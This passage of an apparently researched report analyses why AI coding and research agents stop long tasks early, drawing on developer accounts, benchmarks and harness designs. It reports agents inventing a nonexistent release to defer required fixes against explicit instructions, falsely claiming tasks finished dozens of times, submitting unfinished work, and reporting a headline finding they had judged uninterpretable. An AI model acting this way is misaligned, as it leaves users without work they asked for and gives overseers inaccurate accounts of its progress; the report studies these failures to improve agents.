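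The logs overlap with the reasoning bug for about a week, and the engineer's interruptions rose again in that period, from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. Anthropic reports that a separate change in how Claude Code displays thinking had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If the same change hid the reasoning in these logs, the bug may never have reached this engineer, in which case it would not explain the increase.

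The effort change fits the timing of the stops but not the fall in reading, which began about two weeks earlier. Adaptive thinking and the arrival of Opus 4.6 both fit the timing of the fall in reading, but the postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking. The developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded from the postmortem that the models were not to blame. He is right about the three confirmed faults, but the behavior in February may have had another cause.

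InfoQ (2026) reports a Reddit complaint that raises another possible cause, that Claude Code was handing more work to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model. The postmortem does not discuss this. About a quarter of this engineer's requests in March came from subagents, which Claude Code starts to handle parts of a task, so a change in their model could have affected him.

Other evidence suggests that any rise in stopping was limited to certain kinds of work. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that around the time of the complaint, the tracking site Marginlab still rated Claude Code's performance on its daily benchmark as normal. An agent that quit early would fail more benchmark tasks. Long sessions in a large project may be different because they give the agent many more chances to stop and ask. Anthropic's own tests also failed to reproduce the problems at first. Fortune (2026) reports that many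 heavy users complained of ignored instructions and inappropriate shortcuts, but those complaints weren't specifically about early stopping.

The hook's published log ends before Anthropic corrected anything, so it can't show whether the number of catches fell afterwards. Running the same tasks at high and medium effort, with and without the reasoning bug, would have been even more informative. Anthropic could have run this test, since it controlled all three changes and knew exactly which sessions they affected.

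### Deferring to a release that did not exist

An agent may drop part of its task because it has lost its earlier reasoning, but it can also do so with the instruction still in its context. The developer of the Quality Playbook, an open-source tool, describes such a case in an O'Reilly article. He was using Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to plan releases and pass instructions to a separate Claude Code agent. There was no deadline, and he had told the planning agent that every outstanding fix would go into the current release, version 1.5.6.

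The agent kept proposing to move some fixes to version 1.5.7, which nobody had planned. In one message it accurately repeated his rule against deferring work and still listed several items as acceptable to defer. Later, it put off 11 of 15 findings from a code review. Another time, it asked whether he wanted two problems fixed immediately, but recorded both as deferred before he could answer.

The agent deferred unsolved problems to a future release it had invented, which let it close the current one without fixing them. This was a mild form of abandonment, since the agent kept working and openly listed what it was leaving out. When the developer asked what it meant by "carry-forward", it replied that it had been inventing a phantom release to defer work into. It returned to the habit within a day. The developer treats such self-explanations with caution.

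He asked Cowork to search about six weeks of chat history, and it found more than a dozen cases. In five of them, his rule was still in the conversation when the agent proposed a deferral. The separate Claude Code agent also offered deferral as an option, while noting that his rule excluded it. A shared memory of earlier conversations can't explain that, although both agents read instructions and work from the same project.

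His attempts to stop the habit are also relevant to the phrase counts. After he banned closing questions that began "want me to", the agent predicted in its self-examinations that it would switch to other wording, and he replaced the rule within a day. His new rule described how a finished reply should end, with the work done, no proposed next step and nothing waiting for his approval. He found that this worked across hundreds of turns of planning, review and writing. He also told the agent to ask outright when it needed a decision, so the rule did not prevent useful questions.

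An agent that changes its wording in this way could also lower a stop hook's count without stopping any less often. The daily count in the engineer's log fell from 43 on 18 March to 10 the next day, then rose to 28 on 21 March. The log can't show how much of this variation came from changes in how often the agent stopped and how much from changes in its wording.

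## Claude Sonnet 4.5: stopping early to avoid running out of context

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around the new Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) used the name "context anxiety" for the model's tendency to cut its work short because of the length of the session. Six months later, the stop hook in Claude Code caught only four messages that gave session length as a reason for stopping.

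Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize its progress and hurry to finish its fixes as it neared the end of its context window. It also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of context left. Its estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

The word "anxiety" describes the agent's behavior. It acts as though its context were almost full. Cognition does not publish transcripts or a rate for this behavior. Despite this flaw, the model was better overall, since the rebuilt Devin scored 12% higher on Cognition's end-to-end tests.

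Many early stops have other causes. The Vending-Bench agents broke down without filling their context windows. In *Agent in a Bottle*, one agent stopped after 49 answers with almost all its tokens left because it concluded that its input file held 49 items, despite a warning that a tool had shortened the file. The full file held millions.

### How a model can track its context

A language model cannot directly measure how full its context window is, and its estimates from the text in the window are often wrong. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the company's servers automatically add token counts to Sonnet 4.5's input. A message at the start of the conversation gives the size of the window, normally 200,000 tokens. After every tool call, another message gives the number of tokens used and the number left, such as 35,000 and 165,000.

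Anthropic also trained the model to use these counts, so that it would "persist in the task until the very end" instead of guessing how much context remained. Cognition, however, observed the model underestimating its remaining context and stopping early. Neither company explains why a model that receives exact counts would do this. The model might subtract the context it expects to need for its next steps, but nobody has tested this.

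Other habits of Sonnet 4.5 seemed to depend on how full the context window was. Cognition found that the model ran many tool calls at once early in a session and became more cautious near the limit. Running calls in parallel fills the window faster, which may have led the model to stop early.

### Reminders and a larger window

Cognition first tried telling the model not to wrap up early. Instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough, so Cognition had to repeat them at the end. The second reminder may have helped because the first was many thousands of tokens back by the time the model chose its next action.

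In its October 2025 prompting guide, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may try to wrap up as it nears its context limit. It suggests telling the model that the harness will compact the context automatically, so the work can go on indefinitely. The sample prompt also asks the model to save its progress before the context refreshes and never to stop a task early to save tokens. Telling the model about compaction gives it a reason to continue, because reaching the limit no longer ends the run. Anthropic does not report how well the prompt works.

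Cognition's other remedy was to give the model a larger window than the run could use:

1. The harness requests the million-token version of Sonnet 4.5, which was then in testing.
2. Anthropic's servers tell the model that it has a million tokens.
3. The harness limits actual use to 200,000 tokens.
4. The model never receives a count below 800,000, so it has no sign that the window is nearly full.

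| Tokens used so far | Tokens left, as shown with the standard window | Tokens left, as shown with the million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 165,000 | 965,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 180,000 | 20,000 | 820,000 |

Cognition reports that the model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts. This is the best evidence that the displayed count matters. Input length alone can't explain the difference, because a run that reached 180,000 tokens contained the same amount of text with either window. The evidence is informal, because Cognition gives no figures and does not say whether its reminders remained during the comparison.

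Using the larger window this way cost nothing extra, because Anthropic charged higher prices only for requests above 200,000 tokens. But only some customers had access to it, and Anthropic's current documentation lists a 200,000-token window for Sonnet 4.5, so the remedy no longer seems to be available.

### Summaries and fresh starts

A harness can also deal with the limit by freeing space in the context window. After compaction, the same agent continues from a summary. In a context reset, the harness instead clears the record and starts a new agent, which learns about the work from a written handover.

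*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says compaction does not give the agent a clean slate, so it can keep wrapping up early. This is a little puzzling if the displayed token count is the only cause, because a shorter record should leave more tokens. The summary might mention that the session is long or that the agent was finishing up, and the agent would then read this as part of its situation. Anthropic does not test that possibility.

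Resets worked better, and the company made them essential to its harness for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), published that November, compares the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, which summarizes the post, describes how the harness passes work from one session to the next:

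1. A first agent writes a script that starts the project, a progress file, and a list of more than 200 features the finished program should have.
2. A new agent reads the progress file and the history of code changes.
3. It picks one feature, builds it, and tests it in a browser.
4. It saves the code and marks the feature as passing. This mark is the only part of the list it may edit.
5. The next session starts again at step 2 with an empty context.

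The feature list guards against a form of early stopping that resets can cause. Another summary, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, reports that later agents would see the existing progress and wrongly declare the whole project finished. An agent with no memory of the plan can easily make this mistake, but a list with 150 unfinished features makes it much harder. The same summary describes agents that tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Some concern about the limit is therefore useful, and removing that concern entirely could leave more half-written code.

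Anthropic says resets also complicate the harness, use more tokens and slow runs down. After a reset, the next agent has only the information in the handover. Cognition ran into this problem when it let Sonnet 4.5 manage its own memory. The model wrote notes without being asked, especially near the end of its context window, but sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. Performance fell when Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own summaries. In some runs the model used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

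Anthropic's guide, by contrast, describes Sonnet 4.5 as extremely effective at working out the state of a project from its files, and recommends considering a fresh context instead of compaction. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's harness specifies in advance what the files must record and which ones each new agent should read, whereas Cognition relied on whatever the model chose to write down, and the model could not predict what a later session would need.

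### Which later models stopped doing it

Anthropic reports that the behavior largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, released after Sonnet 4.5, so its engineers could drop the resets and run the agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, stating that the behavior was gone when the company ran the same harness on Opus 4.5 and that the resets had become "dead weight". Neither account includes a count of early stops before and after the change of model.

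Opus 4.5's persistence may not be due entirely to the model itself. According to a November 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive the running token counts. If Opus 4.5 never received them, it may have kept working because it had no signal that its context window was filling up. Window size can't explain the difference, since both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 have 200,000 tokens. Haiku 4.5 would be a useful comparison because it gets the same counts as Sonnet 4.5, but neither Cognition nor Anthropic describes how it behaves near the limit.

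Agents still left work unfinished after context anxiety disappeared. In a later test of the March 2026 harness, Claude Opus 4.6 spent over two hours building a music program without the resets or small stages that earlier versions of the harness had used. A separate checking agent then found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The builder had left recording unfinished even though the run was going well and there is no sign that it was short of context.

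Anthropic still advises developers about agents that stop early. A table of model differences in its *Prompting best practices* lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" for Claude Haiku 5.5 and "finishing long tasks" for Claude Fable 5.1. The table does not indicate whether these models are better or worse than their predecessors, or mention their remaining context.

### What experiments have tested

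No published experiment appears to have varied the token count shown to Sonnet 4.5 while holding all else equal. The explanation that it stops early because it expects to run out of context rests on developers' observations, mainly Cognition's comparison of the two context windows. Two experiments have tested parts of the idea in other settings.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The models had to write out every move in a single reply without tools. The shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, so the answers become very long. Language models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write, and the researchers counted failures with such statements as driven by anxiety.

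| Model | Share of failures counted as anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that made the term "context anxiety" known, had one of the lowest shares of flagged cases. The older Sonnet 3.7 had the highest, although it doesn't receive running counts of its remaining context. Models can evidently give up over length without being told how much room they have. The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't contradict Cognition's account, because each test was a single puzzle, with no long session to cut short. The measure is also too rough to capture small shares reliably. In a comparison with human judgments on 50 samples, it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the cases that people considered free of anxiety.

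Length was sometimes a valid reason for the models to decline to write out an answer. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens to write each move. The largest puzzle has 12 disks and needs 4,095 moves, or about 102,000 tokens, but the Claude models could write at most 64,000. The answer to the 10-disk puzzle, at about 26,000 tokens, was within that limit.

The researchers also asked each model how many tokens its answer had taken. Models that had expressed concern about length overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. This is consistent with Cognition's observation, because a model that overestimates the tokens it has used will underestimate how many it has left. But the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had finished, so the result can't show that a wrong estimate made the model give up.

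Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. On puzzles with seven disks, the share of answers with such complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30. The complaints were therefore not the main reason the model failed on puzzles of that size.

The second experiment changed what agents were told about their budget. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to repair short programs. In one condition, the prompt stated a limit of about 1,500 tokens that the harness did not enforce. These agents used about 9,300 tokens on average, six times the stated limit, and solved 76.5% of the tasks, against 73.5% when the prompt mentioned no limit. If expecting to run out makes an agent stop early,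 they should have stopped sooner and solved fewer tasks.

Nabi and colleagues also tested a countdown much like Anthropic's, which showed the agent how many tokens remained after each attempt. This time the harness enforced the limit. Agents with the countdown solved 58.0% of the tasks, compared with 58.7% for agents that received an irrelevant message of the same kind.

These results are weak evidence about Sonnet 4.5. The agents had little chance to stop early, because the harness kept prompting them for another attempt until the program passed its tests or the run reached a limit. An agent could quit only by sending three replies without code. The models also lacked Anthropic's training on token counts, which may be why the counts affect a model's behavior. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, where agents could choose when to answer, a larger stated budget did make them continue longer.

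A direct test would run Sonnet 4.5 many times on the same long tasks, showing it a 200,000-token window in half the runs and a million-token window in the rest, with the same real limit in every run. The difference in the number of unfinished tasks would measure the effect of the displayed window size. Anthropic could run this test, since it controls the messages its servers add, but it is already retiring the model. Developers can run a similar test on some newer Claude models through task budgets, a feature that gives the model an explicit token allowance.

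## Long-task benchmarks of 2026: runs that end with most of the allowance unused

Cognition and Anthropic described early stopping in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither counted how often it happened. Several benchmarks published in 2026 make it possible to count early stops across thousands of runs. The most detailed numbers come from SkillHorizon, the set of simulated business tasks from October 2026. On its longest tasks, the typical failed run by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 4% of its allowed tool calls before the agent handed in the work.

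### How SkillHorizon builds a long task

Liu and colleagues start from skills, which are written procedures for one kind of job, sometimes with a script. A generator applies the skills to specific records to create pieces of required work, then links them so that later pieces need the results of earlier ones. In the finance tasks, for example, the agent converts each source's records to a standard format, adds up the totals, closes an accounting stage once all its sources are current, and finally publishes the whole release. Adding sources and stages makes the task longer without introducing new skills. The tasks cover seven simulated businesses, including logistics, documentation and manufacturing.

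A scripted solver completes every task before the task enters the benchmark, so none is impossible. A task's size is the number of tokens in the solver's tool calls and their results. A "64K" task takes up to 65,536 tokens and a "1M" task between about 524,000 and 1,049,000. In the documentation business, this means 6 to 10 pages at the smallest size and 52 to 105 at the largest.

The allowance is the solver's total number of calls plus half of its business calls, so it is at most about one and a half times the solver's total. An agent that leaves more than half of the allowance unused has therefore made fewer than three quarters as many calls as the solver. Successful agents typically made 8% to 12% more calls than the solver, so a run that short has almost certainly skipped work.

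Liu and colleagues report two scores. Local-goal completion is the share of all individual goals, such as one page or one booking, that are met when the run ends, counting goals the agent never started in the total. Task success requires meeting every local goal and the conditions on the whole job, such as final delivery. An agent that finished 80 of 81 pages would score 99% on the first measure and zero on the second.

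Agents in this benchmark can't end a run by accident, because they have to submit a final answer and then submit it again when the harness prompts them to confirm. The instructions tell them to compare the goal with their results first, but also allow them to end the task "whether complete or incomplete". That wording could make leaving a task unfinished seem more acceptable than it would be to a real employer.

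### Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol

Each model attempted 210 tasks at each size. The last four columns of the table cover failed runs that ended with the agent submitting an answer, for which Liu and colleagues could measure both progress and calls used.

| Model and task size | Task success | Failed answers measured | Median goals met | Median allowance unused | Under 25% of goals met, over 50% unused |
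|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64K | 78.6% | 41 | 66.7% | 18.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 128K | 58.6% | 82 | 66.1% | 24.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 256K | 44.3% | 112 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 512K | 25.2% | 153 | 3.2% | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1M | 8.1% | 188 | 1.2% | 96.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 64K | 51.4% | 70 | 66.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 128K | 23.3% | 123 | 50.0% | 12.0% | 1.6% |
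| GPT-5.6 Sol, 256K | 10.5% | 166 | 45.6% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 512K | 5.7% | 181 | 34.2% | 25.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1M | 1.9% | 183 | 17.1% | 53.9% | 48.1% |

On the 1M tasks, Gemini succeeded on 17 of 210 and failed 193, and the table covers 188 of those failures. The median run among the 188 met 1.2% of its goals and left 96.1% of its calls unused. On a documentation task with 81 pages and 1,715 allowed calls, that would mean stopping after about 67 calls with one page finished. By the strict definition in the last column, 83.0% of the 188 runs, or 156, stopped early. That is 74% of all the tasks Gemini attempted at this size.

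The 18.1% at the smallest size is unremarkable, because even the solver usually leaves some of the allowance unused.

Lack of skill probably doesn't explain Gemini's results on the longest tasks. It completed 96.7% of the 16 bookings required in the smallest logistics tasks, or about 15, but only 0.4% of the 224 to 320 required in the largest, or about one. The comparison is not exact, since the longer tasks have eight-leg routes instead of four, and an agent that works on many bookings at once may leave a lot of them half done. But xAI's Grok 4.6 completed 89.2% of the bookings at the largest size, and in one run it arranged all 256 after 3,571 calls, 170 of which returned errors.

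GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of its 1,050 tasks, and 746 of those failures (87%) ended in an answer it chose to submit. Many of these runs had used nearly all of their calls, so they weren't early stops. At the smallest size, the median failed run had less than 9% of its allowance left. I calculate from the table's percentages that only about 124 of the 723 measured failures (17%) meet the strict definition of an early stop, against about 313 of 576 (54%) for Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol more often submitted an unfinished or faulty job after a lot of work.

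The model stopped early mostly on the largest tasks. In one documentation task, it completed 11 of 81 pages using 172 of 1,715 calls, submitted a final answer, and confirmed it without doing any more work. At about 16 calls per page, all 81 pages would have taken about 1,270 calls, so the allowance was large enough. The harness had not yet compacted the conversation, so a lost instruction was not the reason. The run doesn't show whether the model expected to run out of context, as developers suspected Sonnet 4.5 did.

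The other three models also stopped early. Across all five, the share of measured failures that met the strict definition rose from 2.4% at the smallest size to 54.0% at the largest. Moving the threshold for unused calls from 50% to 40% or 60% changes the last figure to 58.9% or 47.5%, so it doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. Excluding Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, about 41% of failures at the largest size still qualify.

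Runs in which the harness compacted the conversation at least once met 71.3% of their goals, compared with 37.0% for runs without compaction, but this doesn't show that compaction helps. Runs with compaction averaged 1,159 calls and runs without it averaged 303, and an agent that quits after 100 calls stops before the harness compacts anything. Liu and colleagues make the same point.

All the models ran at roughly medium reasoning effort. A higher setting might have kept them working longer, but the experiment didn't vary it.

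### The same model in a different harness

Liu and colleagues then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks, ten of each size, in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. The allowances and effort setting stayed the same.

| Harness | Succeeded | Submitted a failed answer | Ran out of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark harness | 9 | 38 | 3 |
| Codex | 42 | 8 | 0 |

Success rose from 18% in the main harness to 84% in Codex. In the main harness, the model writes its actions as structured text for the harness to parse, whereas in Codex it calls the business tools directly. Codex also has its own compaction method and reached the model by a different route. Because all of these changed together, the test can't show which one mattered.

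GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the main benchmark is a poor measure of the model alone. The first row by itself would suggest that the model can't handle long finance work. Differences between models still matter, because in the main harness Grok 4.6 succeeded on 71.8% of all tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 18.6%. Perhaps the harness suits some models much better than others.

The test provides limited evidence about early stopping because it used finance, the business in which GPT-5.6 Sol already made the most progress. The model met between 86% and 94% of its local goals there on average at every size, so at most about one run in five can have stopped with under a quarter of the goals met. Codex therefore mostly fixed the last part of the job, in which the agent has to close the accounts and publish a correct release. The same experiment would be much more informative about early stopping on the research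 tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol met only 3.7% of its goals at the largest size.

### Time-outs and voluntary exits

On other long tasks, agents mostly run out of time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, first published in July 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes each. The tasks include reproducing published experiments, repairing broken data pipelines and playing games. A program grades each part of a task and gives the run a score between 0 and 1, with 0.95 needed to pass. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 13 tasks (28.3%), and the average across models was 6.4%.

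Li and colleagues sorted 660 of the failed runs by how they ended. In 518 (78%), time ran out while the agent was still working. In 124 (19%), the agent ended the run itself, and the rest ended because of errors in the harness. The 660 seem to leave out Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because 732 runs failed in total and those two models had exactly 72 failures between them.

The contrast with SkillHorizon is partly due to the type of allowance. Time runs out whatever the agent does, but a call limit is used up only when the agent makes calls. The kind of work probably matters too. A broken pipeline keeps producing errors for the agent to respond to, while a list of 300 bookings requires repeating the same procedure, and the agent has to keep choosing to continue.

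Li and colleagues classify 14 of the 124 voluntary exits as "false finishes", in which the agent had already scored at least 0.75, judged the job done and stopped. They attribute these to weak checking. In the repair tasks, the visible tests cover only file formats and a few simple cases, while most of the score depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. An agent that fixes every failure in the visible tests will think it has finished unless it writes harder tests of its own.

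I find this convincing for the near-complete runs, with one reservation. Seven of the 14 runs came from different models that stopped on the same legal task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. All seven may have missed the same thing because it was hard to find.

The explanation is weaker for the other 110 exits, which ended at lower scores. Kimi K2.6's voluntary exits had an average score of 0.11, so most of the work remained. The agent might have wrongly believed it had finished, or it might have known it hadn't and given up. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require reading the agents' last messages.

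*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) raised the number of tasks to 77 and the time limit to three hours, with a score recorded every 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra passed 37 tasks (48.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32 (41.6%). Across all 15 models, 192 of 1,145 runs passed.

The harness also grades the work each time an agent claims to have finished, and sends the agent back if the work fails. This makes wrong claims easy to count:

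- GPT-6 Astra first claimed to be done after a median of 7 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol after 8.
- On tasks they never solved, they made an average of 24 and 17 claims per run. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, made 58.
- Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two other models usually waited between one and a half and two and a half hours before their first claim.
- Across all models, 92% of claims came in runs that never passed.

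The 92% overstates how often an agent is wrong when it says it has finished, because a run that never passes can contain dozens of such claims and a successful run ends at its first correct one. Agents may also have learned within a run that claiming to be finished gets their work checked without penalty, so claiming again would be a reasonable way to test a fix.

The first claims are better evidence, since the agent has had no such feedback yet. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 24 minutes, about three times its median time to a first claim. The two medians cover different sets of runs, but they suggest that many of its successes came after it had declared the job done at least once. Those runs would have failed in a harness that accepted the first claim.

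### Finding the flaw and handing in the work anyway

In research tasks, agents often notice what is wrong, so weak checking doesn't fully explain their failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks taken from published papers. The agent gets the state of the field and an open question, and has to plan, experiment, write a report and review it with no human involved. Another agent then read all the files from each of the 800 runs and labeled the failures, using 45 patterns that human experts had identified.

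The Qwen3.7-Max run that stopped after four turns and asked for its next instruction is an example of early stopping. The average run lasted 92 steps. The study counts early stopping together with two other patterns, polishing a minor improvement and sticking with a failed approach. The three make up 11% of the labels in their group, or about 390 labels over the 800 runs. If they were evenly split, early stopping would appear in about 130 runs, or 16%, but the split could be quite uneven. These labels are also among the study's less certain ones, because they require a judgment about what the agent should have done next. The runs also had fixed limits on time and tokens, so some agents may have stopped because they were short of either, though that is unlikely for a run that ended after 65 seconds.

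Much more often, in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent found a serious flaw and reported its conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent compared a simple model for forecasting the load on heating and cooling systems with a neural network, and the simple model won by 22.4%. While reviewing its own report, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison with very little work, but it did neither and reported the 22.4% in the abstract.

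The unused allowance doesn't capture this kind of early stopping well, since the agent had gone through every stage of the task. An agent that doesn't see the problem needs better tests, but one that has written the problem down needs to be kept from submitting until it has dealt with it.

The study concludes that the fault lies in the models rather than the harnesses, because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations. Its design can't really support that conclusion, because no model ran in more than one harness. Six of the combinations use Claude Code, and Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each appear with one model. When Liu and colleagues ran the same model in two harnesses, the success rate was more than four times as high in one as in the other.

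### When stopping early costs something

If the agent would have failed anyway, an early stop saves money. The three-hour runs in the second terminal benchmark show what the extra time bought:

| Hour of the run | Share of all spending | Share of all solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% |
| Second | 31% | 21% |
| Third | 51% | 21% |

Later hours cost more because the harness sends the model a longer record at every step. A task solved in the third hour cost about $708, compared with $90 in the first. Li and colleagues did not include the discounts that companies give for text they have already processed, so the real gap is smaller. Depending on the model, 83% to 99% of the spending went on tasks it never solved.

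The effect of stopping early depends heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of its 36 tasks in the first hour, so ending every run at that point would have reduced its total by two. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took a median of 121 minutes to solve a task, and a one-hour limit would have dropped it from fourth place to ninth. It was slow because each step took 141 seconds. It needed a median of 58 steps per solved task, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68.

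A model that takes more steps doesn't necessarily pass more tasks. In the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 averaged 302 steps per task and passed one task, while GPT-5.5 averaged 208 and passed seven. Further work can also lower a run's score, and in 65 runs of the second version the final score was clearly lower than at the 30-minute or 60-minute check. Most of these runs were games and puzzles, where a bad move can undo earlier progress. But more runs improved, with 181 raising their score by more than 0.05 after the first hour and 38 of those going on to pass.

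SkillHorizon allows a similar comparison for calls instead of minutes. Liu and colleagues took the runs that had hit at least one failure by the time they had used as many calls as the solver, and compared task success at that point with task success at the full allowance. It rose from 13.6% to 70.8% at the smallest size and from 5.3% to 27.4% at the largest. Extra calls greatly helped the agents that used them, but helped less on long tasks, where many agents had already stopped or were far behind.

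Stopping early did not reduce the number of successes on some of the longest tasks. None of the five models completed any research or manufacturing task at the 1M size, however long they worked. Stopping early could only reduce partial results there, and the value of those depends on the job. Half of an accounting release is useless because nobody can publish it, while 40 published pages out of 81 are still useful to somebody.

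The remaining allowance also helps only if the agent uses it on the part that is failing. In one of the AutoResearch tasks, an agent had to solve six problems, and its score was the average of its margins over the best published results. It was ahead on four of them, but its margin on a problem about fluid flow was −12.1, which lowered the average to −2.03. The agent identified this problem as the dominant one, made one unsuccessful attempt at it, and then used its remaining effort to improve its margin on a problem where it was already ahead, from 0.38 to 0.79. That raised the average by 0.07, whereas halving the deficit on the fluid problem would have raised it by about 1.

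## Harness design: how a message ends a run and what keeps it going

SkillHorizon's double submission kept agents from ending a run by accident, but in most everyday agent software one conversational sentence from the model can end an overnight run. Developers have tried to prevent this with different ending rules, prompts that encourage persistence, scripts that block the agent from stopping, and loops that restart it. Few have published figures on how well these work.

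### How a progress note ends a run

GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, describes a loop that, like Codex's, ends when the model replies without a tool call, even if the reply mentions further work.

In this invented example, a user leaves an agent to translate 30 help pages overnight:

| Reply | What the model sends | Harness that ends on plain text | Harness that requires a finish call |
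|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll start with page 1", with a call to open it | Opens the page | Opens the page |
| 2 to 20 | Calls to save each translation and open the next page | Runs each call | Runs each call |
| 21 | "Ten of 30 pages are done. Next I'll translate page 11", with no call | Ends the run | Reminds the model to continue or finish |
| 22 | A call to open page 11, if the run is still going | Never receives it | Opens the page |

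Replies 1 and 21 both announce the next step, but only reply 1 includes a call. A question such as "Should I translate the product names too?" would also end the run. A user at the keyboard could type "yes" within seconds, but this user is away and is left without 20 pages of the translation.

The software may also report the half-finished job as done. Copilot sends one signal when it stops processing and another when the model marks the task complete. GitHub recommends the first as the reliable sign that the agent has stopped, but a scheduler that treats it as success would record the job as finished after ten translated pages.

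### Requiring a finish call

Agent frameworks use different signals to end a run. According to a survey in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits and the open-source framework LangGraph end a run when the model replies without calling a tool. Hugging Face's smolagents and Google's Agent Development Kit give the model a dedicated tool for finishing. Other frameworks search the model's text for an agreed marker.

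A harness with a finish tool still needs a rule for messages that contain no tool call. Copilot's autopilot mode, meant for unattended work, answers them with a reminder that includes the line "If you were planning, stop planning and start implementing." The reminder also includes an instruction not to declare completion while open questions, errors or steps remain. GitHub gives no figures for how many runs this keeps from ending early.

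The harness in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, has one call for completing a task and another for escalating to a human. It ends the run after 80 steps or three messages in a row without a tool call. The escalation call lets a blocked agent stop without claiming to have finished, and the message limit prevents what happened in Vending-Bench, where o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages without a proper tool call. A finish tool doesn't prevent early endings if the harness also accepts plain text as an ending, as the one in *HybridResearcher* (2026) does.

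Ending a run when the model replies in plain text makes sense in a chat, where no task remains after the model answers a question. For unattended work, requiring a finish call is the better default, but it prevents only accidental endings, because an agent that wrongly judges its task complete will still make the call.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested evidence-carrying termination, a stricter method meant to block endings the evidence doesn't support. Of 66 runs resumed from a point where the work was incomplete, 40 ended prematurely without support under a comparison controller, and none did under the stricter method. However, properly supported completions rose only from 92 to 97 of 132 runs, half of which had resumed from a clean starting point. Each run had only four more decisions and three more tool calls, which may have been too few for some agents to finish.

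### Waiting and asking without stopping

A harness that never ends a run creates a different problem, as the pauses, repeated messages and inbox checks in the AI Village showed.

Claude Code makes some of this polling unnecessary. An agent can start a long command in the background and end its turn, and the program wakes it with the result when the command finishes. The agent can also schedule its own wake-ups. If the user has set a goal, Claude Code asks the agent to check on background work after 30 minutes, then an hour later, then two hours after that. Anthropic limits an idle session to three of these check-ins until the user sends another prompt. o3, which checked its inbox every ten minutes, would have done so 21 times in the same three and a half hours. However, a job that hangs after the third check-in could delay the goal until the user returns.

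Scheduled wake-ups also make it easier to postpone work. An agent that says "I'll check back in an hour" is stalling if it has other work available, even though the message sounds responsible and uses almost none of the allowance.

A harness can similarly let an agent ask a question without ending its run. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes a tool that lets the model ask the user something and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. The translating agent could ask about product names, translate the other text, and correct the names in the morning.

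### Prompts that ask for persistence

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* suggests the line "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". To prevent accidental endings, its sample coding prompt also includes the instruction "make sure you ACTUALLY make the tool call, instead of ending your turn".

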